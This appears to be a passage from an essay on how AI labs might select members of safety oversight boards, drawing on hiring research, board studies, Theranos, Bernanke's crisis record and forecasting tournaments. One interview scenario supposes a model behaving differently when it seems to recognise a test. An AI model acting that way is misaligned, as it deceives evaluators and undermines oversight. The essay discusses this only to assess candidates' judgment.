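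The two sides drew opposite conclusions from one sentence in a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues. Oh, Mendoza and Le quoted the part stating that validities are roughly equal in concurrent and predictive studies. Sackett and colleagues replied with the rest of the sentence, which states that validities in both are higher than in studies where the employer had used the test for hiring. For cognitive ability tests, validity was 0.34 in concurrent studies and 0.26 where the employer had used the test. One would expect this gap if selecting people on a test narrows the range of their scores. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett's side also said they support correction whenever the necessary information exists.

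More recent work on cognitive ability mostly supports the lower figures. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that corrections for range restriction now make little difference in about 75% of cases. They think this is because employers increasingly demand degrees, which has made applicants for a given occupation more alike, so national figures exaggerate how much their scores vary. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) put the validity of ability tests at 0.22 in studies from this century.

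The ranking of methods is also in dispute. *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) objects to comparing corrected figures with uncorrected ones, and to comparing methods, such as interviews, with psychological qualities, such as intelligence. *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2025) rejects this critique. The second objection is still a useful warning. Interview questions may partly measure intelligence, so the success of structured interviews does not show that intelligence is unimportant.

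A lab doesn't have to wait for psychologists to settle this dispute before using structured interviews. A structured interview picks the better of two candidates 67% of the time by the 1998 estimate and 64% by the 2022 one, and both reviews rank it above an unstructured interview. The dispute matters more for ability tests, which pick the better candidate 67% of the time by the 1998 estimate but 57% by the most recent one.

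### What makes an interview structured

Interviewers first work out what the job requires and write questions about those requirements. Every candidate gets the same questions. Before the first interview, the interviewers describe what a weak, a middling and a strong answer would contain. They then score each answer separately instead of forming one overall impression.

The content of an interview matters as well as its format. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined results for 86,311 people and found that validity depended partly on whether the questions were about hypothetical situations, the job or the candidate's psychology. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* argues that structured interviews predict well when they measure the same abilities that the job demands. Asking every candidate for a safety committee about leadership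 style would be consistent but would reveal little about how they assess evidence.

An interviewer could ask, "When have you had to stop or delay something your colleagues wanted before you could be sure you were right? What did you know then, what else could you have found out, and what would have changed your mind?"

Another question could describe a release. A model has passed every threshold in the company's safety framework. Two days before launch, an outside tester reports that the model twice behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test. The chief executive says that nobody at the company can reproduce the result and that a competitor is about to release a similar model. What would you do before the launch date?

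| Score | Past decision | Hypothetical release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defends the decision only by how it turned out | Approves or refuses at once, or leaves it to the chief executive |
| 3 | Explains the main uncertainty and one attempt to reduce it | Asks to see the tester's evidence, but cannot say what result would settle the matter |
| 5 | Gives the evidence on both sides as it stood then, a check that was missing, and what would have changed the decision | Names the facts that matter most, who outside management could supply them, and what to do if they do not arrive in time |

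A candidate could score 5 on the second question and still approve the launch. If the scale rewarded delay, it would measure caution, and candidates would soon guess the right answer. The interviewers should write down their scores before discussing them, so that the most senior person does not decide for everyone.

The scale also depends on its writer's idea of good judgment. Managers who want a quick launch might write one that gives a high score for trusting the company's own tests, so someone outside management should write or at least approve the scale.

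Candidates can prepare for both questions. They can polish a story about the past, so interviewers should ask who else was involved and could confirm it. The hypothetical question is harder to rehearse, but what people say they would do under pressure can differ from what they do. Asking both gives the panel some protection, because a candidate who describes careful checks in the hypothetical case should be able to point to one they have made.

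### Work samples and other tests

A work sample for an overseer could be to spend an hour reading an unfamiliar safety report and then answer questions about it. Suppose the report states that a safeguard stopped all 50 attacks in a test and concludes that it is reliable. A good candidate would notice that a safeguard with a 5% failure rate would still have an 8% chance of stopping 50 attacks in a row (0.95^50). They would also ask who designed the attacks and whether the attackers could adapt after failing.

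Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already know the job. This is a problem when choosing people to oversee labs, because the candidates who know most about evaluating models have often worked at one. A panel can reduce the problem by explaining the technical terms in advance and scoring the questions that candidates ask. It should hold the exercise in person, because a candidate at home could use an AI model to find the flaws.

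Situational judgment tests are less attractive here. Their main advantage is that they are cheap to give to thousands of applicants, which doesn't help a panel with ten candidates. They also need agreed right answers, and experts may disagree about when to delay a model. *The validity of single-response situational judgment tests* (2025) reports a corrected validity of only 0.20 for a newer version that gives candidates one response to judge, and most of the studies behind that figure took place in laboratories where little was at stake.

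Cognitive ability tests would probably add little to other selection methods. In a simulation with six methods, Sackett and colleagues found that leaving out ability tests lowered the combined validity only from 0.61 to 0.56. Ability tests also show an average gap of 0.79 standard deviations between Black and white people's scores in the US, compared with 0.23 for structured interviews. Relying on ability tests could therefore exclude many good Black candidates while improving prediction only slightly.

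### Whether the findings apply to overseers

Nearly all of this evidence uses supervisors' ratings to measure performance, and an overseer has no supervisor. Lab managers or fellow overseers could provide ratings instead, but managers have a reason to mark down anyone who delays their releases, and fellow overseers may reward people who are easy to work with. Even in ordinary jobs, supervisors' ratings may miss a lot. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point out that cognitive ability predicts performance on a handgun-shooting task better than it predicts these ratings. Sackett and colleagues accept that supervisors' ratings may be deficient and that their own conclusions apply only to performance measured this way.

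The closest evidence in Sackett and colleagues' review concerns assessment centres, which employers use mainly for managerial jobs. Candidates work through simulated tasks while trained observers score them, much as Facebook's staff watched possible Oversight Board members discuss trial cases. Sackett and colleagues first put the validity of assessment centres at 0.29. They raised it to 0.33 after learning that the reliability of job performance ratings is only 0.46 for managers, compared with 0.61 for other employees. This correction treats disagreement between raters as error. Some disagreement about overseers' performance would instead reflect different views on how much risk a lab should take, which a statistical correction can't resolve.

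Schmidt and Hunter reported that ability tests predicted performance much better in professional and managerial jobs (0.58) than in unskilled ones (0.23). Both figures include the disputed correction, which weakens the case for giving such tests to board candidates. These candidates have also passed through demanding universities and careers, so they probably differ less in general ability than ordinary applicants do, but they differ greatly in what they know about AI. An economist and a machine learning professor could both be excellent candidates, and a knowledge exercise would quickly show how much help each would need with a safety report.

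Overseers also do two different kinds of work. Sackett and colleagues distinguish typical performance, how well people do over a long period, from maximum performance, what they can do in a short burst of full effort. Reading every report and following up small discrepancies depends on typical performance. An emergency meeting about a dangerous model is closer to maximum performance, and so is an interview. A panel may therefore learn more from an interview about how a candidate would handle the emergency than about whether they would do the reading.

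A lab has too few overseers to measure how well its selection method predicts their judgment, but it could at least keep the scores and compare them with the overseers' later decisions. That might reveal an obvious fault, such as a question on which every candidate scores 5.

Finally, how much one good appointment helps depends on the rest of the board. One member who finds a missing safety approval can change everyone's mind, but two who are right can still be outvoted. If the quality of a five-member committee's decisions were simply the average of its members' judgment, using a structured interview to choose the best of ten candidates for one seat would raise that average by only 0.13 standard deviations (0.65 divided by five). On a committee where Zico Kolter already understands the tests, the third-best scorer on a technical exercise could be more useful than the best, if the third-best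 would insist on talking to the engineers.

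## What a career record predicts

Before interviewing anyone, a selection panel usually has a list of the posts each candidate has held. Years of experience barely predict job performance, but a career record also shows which boards people have sat on, which industries they know and whom they have worked with.

### An algorithm for choosing directors

In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021) tested whether algorithms could predict which independent directors of listed US companies would do well. They identified 41,015 appointments between 2000 and 2014 and had voting results for 24,054 of them. The algorithms used only facts that a nominating committee could have known at the time, such as a candidate's past jobs and other board seats, the company's finances and who was already on the board.

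The researchers trained the algorithms on 18,476 appointments from 2000 to 2011, then tested the predictions on 5,578 appointments from 2012 to 2014. They measured performance by the share of shareholder votes each director received over the first three years, minus the average for directors standing at that company. Subtracting the average matters because angry shareholders may vote against a whole board.

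One of the two most accurate algorithms combined many small decision trees. The 1% of directors with the lowest predicted support got 3.1 percentage points less than the average at their companies, and the 1% with the highest got 1.2 points more. The differences in between were small, with directors at the 10th percentile of predictions getting 0.1 points more than average and those at the 90th getting 0.8 points more. The method is therefore better at spotting a few poor choices than at ranking acceptable candidates. A conventional regression could not predict the later votes at all.

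A warning about an appointee is useful only if someone better was available. Nobody can observe how rejected candidates would have done, so Erel and colleagues looked at people who had joined the board of a smaller company within 100 miles and within a year of the appointment. These people, an average of 147 for each seat, would probably have accepted an offer from the larger company, and the votes they got at the smaller one served as an estimate of how they would have done there.

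Directors in the bottom tenth of predictions ranked at the 23rd percentile among these alternatives, and those in the top tenth ranked at the 80th. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the researchers compared the bottom group with the most promising alternatives and the top group with the least promising. But directors predicted to do better also ranked higher when compared with everyone in the pool.

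### Traits that companies overvalue

Erel and colleagues compared directors whose predictions and later votes were both in the bottom tenth with the candidates who had the best predictions for the same seats.

| Trait | Predictably unpopular directors | Promising candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies' boards, past and present | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Unlisted companies' boards, past and present | 10.6 | 2.6 |
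| Current board seats | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| People in professional network | 1,714 | 1,261 |
| Men | 88% | 83% |
| Attended an Ivy League university | 15% | 15% |
| Past directorships in the same industry | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Past jobs in the same industry | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Companies seem to treat a long list of directorships as a sign of quality, but it may only mean the person has little time. Some companies may have wanted an undemanding colleague. Predictably unpopular appointments were more common where managers were well protected from shareholders and more of the directors had joined under the current chief executive.

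The figures on industry experience are mixed and very small. It also had almost no relation to votes in the researchers' conventional regressions. Competent supervisory boards helped German banks in the financial crisis, but votes can miss the value of such competence because shareholders vote mostly in calm years, when they can't see whether a director understands the business. Erel and colleagues warn that their algorithm could also miss the value of specialised industry knowledge, so their results don't show that an AI safety committee can do without technical experts.

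### Why votes are an imperfect measure of judgment

Average support for a new director is about 95%, so the algorithms were predicting small differences in approval. Shareholders also don't hear what directors say in meetings, and their votes may reflect a director's committee assignment rather than the director's judgment. Sitting on the committee that sets executives' pay lowered the predicted vote by 0.22 points on average, while sitting on the audit committee raised it by 0.16.

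Many investors also take advice from firms that recommend how to vote. Erel and colleagues got similar results at companies where a few large institutions, which rely less on this advice, owned more of the shares. They also tried other measures, including share prices, which fell by an average of 1.94% around the announcement of directors in the bottom tenth of predictions and rose by 0.75% for those in the top tenth. This is some reassurance, but share prices, like votes, reflect what investors think.

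In a separate test, the algorithm predicted who would leave within two years. Of the tenth it ranked most likely to leave, 43% did, compared with under 2% of the tenth it ranked least likely. Early departure can indicate a bad match, but this measure would also count Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a failure, although he left Anthropic's trust after seven months for a senior job at the company.

An AI overseer whose duty is to a mission can do the job well and still be unpopular with shareholders, so votes can't be defended here on the grounds that directors work for shareholders. If a member of OpenAI's safety committee rightly blocked a very profitable model, shareholders might be furious.

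### Appointments through personal networks

Most new directors already know someone on the board, or know someone who does. In *Director Appointments*, Cai, Nguyen and Walkling (2022) studied 9,801 appointments between 2003 and 2014. They found that 69% of new directors had worked with a board member, or with someone who had, compared with 13% of potential candidates. In an earlier version of the paper, the share was 90% for the large companies in the S&P 500.

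The 69% and 13% figures imply that a connected person is about 15 times as likely to get a seat as an unconnected one, but the potential candidates include thousands of people whom a given company would never consider. Among people who had joined similar companies' boards in the same metropolitan area at about the same time, a connection raised the odds of appointment by 64%. Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from who is nearby, available and well regarded.

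Connections can help a board. A work tie raised the odds of an all-male board appointing a woman by 32%, and the odds of a board appointing someone with a skill it lacked by 30%. Directors may be more willing to take a chance on an unusual candidate if a colleague can vouch for them. When more complex companies announced a connected director, their share prices rose by 1.5% more, according to a summary by Drexel LeBow, the business school where two of the researchers worked.

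Ties to the chief executive had the opposite effect, lowering both share prices and votes. This fits the earlier finding that directors recommended by chief executives drew more dissent. But *The importance of network recommendations in the director labor market* reports no evidence that investors react worse to personally referred directors in general.

Knowing a candidate personally is most useful when public information is scarce. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* describes a study of chief executives who had previously worked with one of their company's directors. They brought shareholders extra returns in continental Europe, but not in countries such as the US and UK, where companies must disclose more about executives' backgrounds. Directors' arguments in private meetings are rarely public anywhere, so former colleagues may know things about a prospective overseer that no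 search would find. A panel should ask these colleagues what the candidate did, as well as whether they would recommend the candidate.

### Theranos's board

In July 2011, George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, met Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. The meeting was scheduled for ten minutes but lasted two and a half hours. Shultz was struck by her "purity of motivation" and joined the board that month. Three years later, nearly all the other outside directors had joined through his introductions, according to *A singular board at Theranos* (Parloff, 2014). They included Henry Kissinger, two former senators, an admiral and James Mattis, a retired general.

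In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* questioned whether Theranos's tests were reliable. Reingold (2015) pointed out in *Theranos' board* that only one of the company's 12 directors was still a licensed medical expert and that none had formal expertise in accounting or law. Six were retired officials with no medical or technological experience, and their average age was 80. Theranos replied that its directors included an epidemiologist, a respected physician and a renowned engineer, and that it had a separate medical advisory board.

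Two weeks later Theranos cut the board to five people, including Holmes and her chief operating officer, and moved both physicians to an advisory role. The directors announced that they stood "wholeheartedly behind the management", Fortune (2015) reported. By March 2017 the company had still not commissioned an outside investigation, according to Axios (2017).

Shultz and Admiral Gary Roughead testified that they had believed Theranos ran all its tests on its own technology. "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me," Shultz said, according to BenefitsPRO (2017). Ilya Sutskever later also said "It didn't occur to me" about not checking the claims in his memo on Sam Altman.

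Mattis at least pushed for a good check in 2013, when he wanted the navy to compare Theranos's devices with the ones its ships already used, but the comparison never happened. *Former Theranos board member, investor testifies against Elizabeth Holmes* (Ordonez, 2021) reports that he told the jury at Holmes's fraud trial she was his only source of information about the devices. Holmes had wanted him for his knowledge of leadership and team building, according to Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial*, and he had no medical background. In 2022 the jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

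Theranos is famous because it failed, and many boards full of retired statesmen never cause a scandal. Medical knowledge was not enough either, since the board had two physicians when the *Journal* published its story. A doctor who never asks to see the laboratory's results is not much more useful than a director without medical training. But directors need some knowledge to realise which results to ask for, and most of these directors lacked it.

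### When to trust experienced intuition

Shultz and Mattis had decades of experience making hard decisions in war and government, but not in medical testing. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when experience makes intuition trustworthy. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in judgment, while Gary Klein had studied experts with excellent instincts, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

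"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that intuition becomes skilled only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced neonatal nurses can detect a baby's infection before the blood test is positive, because infections produce recognisable signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. A stock trader has no such reliable cues, since any useful public information is already in the price.

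Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early 1900s who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. An overseer who approves a series of risky models and sees no incident could likewise wrongly conclude that warnings are usually exaggerated.

Some of an AI overseer's tasks meet the two conditions much better than others.

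| Task | Reliable cues | Feedback | Useful experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a safeguard will withstand attack | Some, though new models can fail in new ways | Hours or days, if testers attack it | Attacking or repairing many safeguards |
| Judging whether a chief executive is candid | Some, such as statements that don't match documents | Months or years, if ever | Audits, investigations or lawsuits in which the facts came out |
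| Choosing directors | Weak | Years | Appointing many people and following how they did |
| Deciding whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe | Largely unknown, with few comparable cases | Rare and often misleading | Similar decisions elsewhere, such as whether to continue a drug trial |

Skill in one of these tasks does not guarantee skill in another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and give the example of auditors, who may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Zico Kolter's instinct that a safeguard is weak therefore deserves more weight than his instinct, or almost anyone's, about whether to delay a launch.

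Confidence doesn't distinguish skilled intuition from guesswork, because people without skill can feel just as sure. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he understood each one. Results from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted how candidates performed there, yet the feeling persisted. Selection panel members should expect the same feeling about a candidate they like.

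Statistical formulas often do better than people in such conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in eight. But building a formula requires many similar cases and a reliable measure of success. AI labs have neither for their overseers, so a panel has to examine each candidate's past decisions one at a time.

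### Ben Bernanke in 2007 and 2008

Ben Bernanke, now a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022. These facts show that other people thought highly of him. To find out how well he decides, a panel would choose specific decisions and establish what he knew or could have found out at the time, before considering the results.

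On 28 March 2007, Bernanke told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the wider damage from subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit, "seems likely to be contained". The worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed. He gave three reasons for his view in his testimony, *The economic outlook* (Bernanke, 2007). Subprime loans with variable rates were just under 10% of all outstanding mortgages, other mortgages were performing well, and the weakness in housing had not spread much to the rest of the economy. He also warned that the housing slump might worsen, perhaps because of subprime loans, and might affect jobs and spending.

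So Bernanke had identified the danger but thought it unlikely to materialise. The trouble in subprime lending was publicly known, and the Joint Economic Committee's notice for the hearing, *The Economic Outlook* (2007), referred to a "downward spiral". But Bernanke told the committee that inflation was the greater risk, and the Fed was keeping its interest rate at 5.25%. He was not alone in his priorities, since The Washington Times (2007) scolded investors for ignoring that part of the Fed's message.

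The weak point was Bernanke's evidence that the subprime problem would be contained. Healthy repayments on other mortgages showed that most borrowers were coping, but not which banks and funds held securities built from subprime loans, or whether those institutions could pay their debts if the securities lost value. The Fed supervised many large banks and could have asked them about both. A panel should ask Bernanke whether it did, and what the banks answered.

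It is also unclear how confident he was. If "likely" meant 70%, the crisis is only modest evidence against his judgment, because well-judged 70% forecasts are wrong three times in ten. If he meant 99%, it is strong evidence.

Bernanke did change course. The Fed began lowering its interest rate in September 2007 and had cut it almost to zero by December 2008. It also lent huge sums to banks and to the insurer AIG, though it did not save the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Bernanke had spent years studying how bank failures worsened the Great Depression, which prepared him better to contain a panic than to predict one.

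Assessors disagree about Bernanke partly because they are judging different decisions. At a later hearing of the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Chuck Schumer told him that "the subprime mess has not been contained" and had spread through the economy. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs Anthropic's trust, praised Bernanke for guiding the country through the crisis, according to Anthropic. Schumer was right about the forecast, and Shah has a good case about the response, though he was praising someone his trust had just appointed. The response is also harder to credit to one person, because Bernanke shared the decisions with his colleagues, the Treasury and Congress, and nobody knows how a different chair would have done.

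A panel would learn the most by asking when, in the months in between, Bernanke stopped believing that the damage would be contained, what changed his mind, and who had told him earlier that he was wrong. It could check his answers unusually well, because the Fed publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Most candidates have no such transcripts, so a panel would have to ask for documents written at the time or speak to colleagues who argued against the decision.

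## What forecasting records predict

In 2007, Ben Bernanke told Congress that the subprime damage was likely to be contained. Nobody could score his forecast because he didn't state a numerical probability. Participants in forecasting tournaments do, so anyone can later calculate whose forecasts were closer to what happened. Few board candidates have a tournament record, but such a record measures fairly directly how someone handles incomplete evidence.

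### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A useful forecaster also distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose a lab tests 20 safeguards and ten fail. One forecaster gave every safeguard a 50% chance of failing. Another gave ten safeguards an 80% chance, and eight of those failed, and gave the other ten a 20% chance, and two of those failed. Both were perfectly calibrated, but the second was much more useful because their forecasts separated the strong safeguards from the weak ones.

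The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25. The second has a squared gap of 0.04 on 16 safeguards and 0.64 on four, for an average of 0.16. If the second forecaster had exaggerated by saying 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%, the score would have been 0.20. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by stating what they believe.

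Many researchers also add the squared gap for the event not happening. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament among five university groups. The questions resembled those the intelligence community gives its own analysts, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was the most accurate group.

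*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Their average age was 36, and 83% were men. Over the two years, participants forecast 199 outcomes and could revise their probabilities until each question closed, after 102 days on average.

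The researchers randomly assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams that could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. Some participants also received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers chose the 60 most accurate people, about 2% of the total, as superforecasters and put them in five elite teams.

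The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, on the scale from 0 to 2, according to when people made their forecasts.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

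Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. On a yes-or-no question, giving 69% to the outcome that occurs results in a score of 0.19, and giving it 56% results in 0.39.

If the top 60 had only been lucky in the first year, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average in the second. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that it stayed high for two years in a row. This is strong evidence of skill, but their record probably overstates how well a superforecaster would do elsewhere. By the second year they were working with other excellent forecasters, which itself improves accuracy, and a superforecaster who joined a safety committee would not have those teammates.

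The effects of training and teams are less certain than the table suggests. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* re-analysed the data using a model of each person's underlying ability, and disputes the original interpretation, arguing that uncontrolled differences in method affected it. Mellers and colleagues had ruled out one such difference, finding that trained people and team members did not do better merely because they made their forecasts later or revised them more often. Training takes less than an hour, so a lab could reasonably offer it to every overseer even if the true benefit is small.

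### Who forecasts well

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) looked for the traits behind these differences in more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. The more accurate forecasters had higher cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded, meaning that they weighed evidence without favouring what they already believed. They also spent longer on each question and changed their forecasts more often.

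A selection panel could test a candidate's knowledge in an afternoon. Open-mindedness is harder to test, because most candidates know they should claim to have it. The panel would find it even harder to tell from an interview how often a candidate revises their views, but a few months of public forecasting would leave a record of it.

Team members who commented more were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2 in each year). Writing comments may have helped them think, or the most committed people may have both commented more and forecast better. Either way, a candidate who forecasts well but rarely explains their reasoning would be less valuable on a committee, because a member's good estimate is useful there only if it persuades the others.

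### The record on AI

Most of the tournament's questions were about politics and economics. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in these fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, later scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that already had answers. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to what AI systems went on to achieve, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

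| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, because the superforecasters did better on other topics. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A habit of expecting slow change would explain why the superforecasters did better on hydrogen and worse on AI.

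Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The questions somewhat favored these rules, because many were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

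Newer surveys found the same underestimation. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert thought AI would solve 33% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. One reader replied that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the score was noisy, but the experts were still off by about five years.

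Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

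AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

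The company leaders have the best recent forecasting record on AI, which is awkward for anyone choosing overseers, because overseers are supposed to check those same leaders. The leaders had unusual access to unreleased models and a financial reason to predict fast progress, which happened to be the right prediction in this period. Their record does not show that they would predict dangers as accurately as they predicted achievements.

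Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one-year forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

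### Whether general skill carries over

Some forecasting skill transfers between subjects. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that practised forecasters without medical expertise appear to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several pandemic questions. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

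Superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections did not, however, enable them to predict how fast AI would improve, whereas AI experts at least knew which trends to extend. Judging how likely something is by how often it has happened before works well when the world is fairly stable, but it is misleading when that thing has only just started to happen.

Superforecasters have since revised their views on AI more than the experts have. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, on a scale that compares AI with earlier technologies. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030. Willingness to revise is one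 of the traits that made superforecasters accurate, so their early misses on AI are a weaker reason to distrust them than they were in 2025.

Another problem is that an overseer may have to consider harms that would take years to appear, while the intelligence tournaments asked about events that *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes as a few weeks to several months away. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. If one candidate thinks AI will probably destroy humanity and another thinks the idea is absurd, their forecasting records so far are little help in deciding who is right.

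### Paul Christiano's forecasts

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, has published numerical forecasts about AI for years. One of the best known came from a November 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. They disagreed about how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. He also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

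In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. People argued about the terms, because Yudkowsky had at one point said "by end of 2025" and Christiano had meant a system built before the contest. The prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had therefore given an 8% chance to something that happened. On the simpler scale from 0 to 1, his Brier score for the gold medal is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71. But neither system solved the sixth problem, so Christiano's 4% forecast scored an excellent 0.002. He was also a little unlucky about the medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) noted that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. The 4% forecast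 would have scored badly a year later, because several AI systems got full marks in July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

Yudkowsky gave the medal twice the probability that Christiano did. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted them equally should therefore have come to favour Yudkowsky's view two to one. If no AI had won gold, they should have favoured Christiano's only slightly, by 92 to 84. Christiano calculated this in advance, but then accepted that a real observer could reasonably change their mind much less, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. He called the bet a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

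A selection panel can learn more from what he wrote around the forecast than from the score. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* records that looking up past problems and medal thresholds moved him from 4% to 8%, which was the right direction. He also stated how losing would change his other beliefs. His probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden leap in AI's abilities from 30% to perhaps 50%. Few people say in advance how their beliefs would change, and an interviewer can ask him whether he made those changes when he lost.

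### Forecasts of a catastrophe

In a footnote to the statement about his appointment, Christiano estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. He added that the numbers conveyed roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

Anyone can check whether the two numbers are consistent. A steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³). For the total to reach his 15%, the risk would have to average nearly 6% a year over the last two years if the first passes safely. That rise fits his view that AI may soon automate AI research, though a panel could ask him why it isn't larger.

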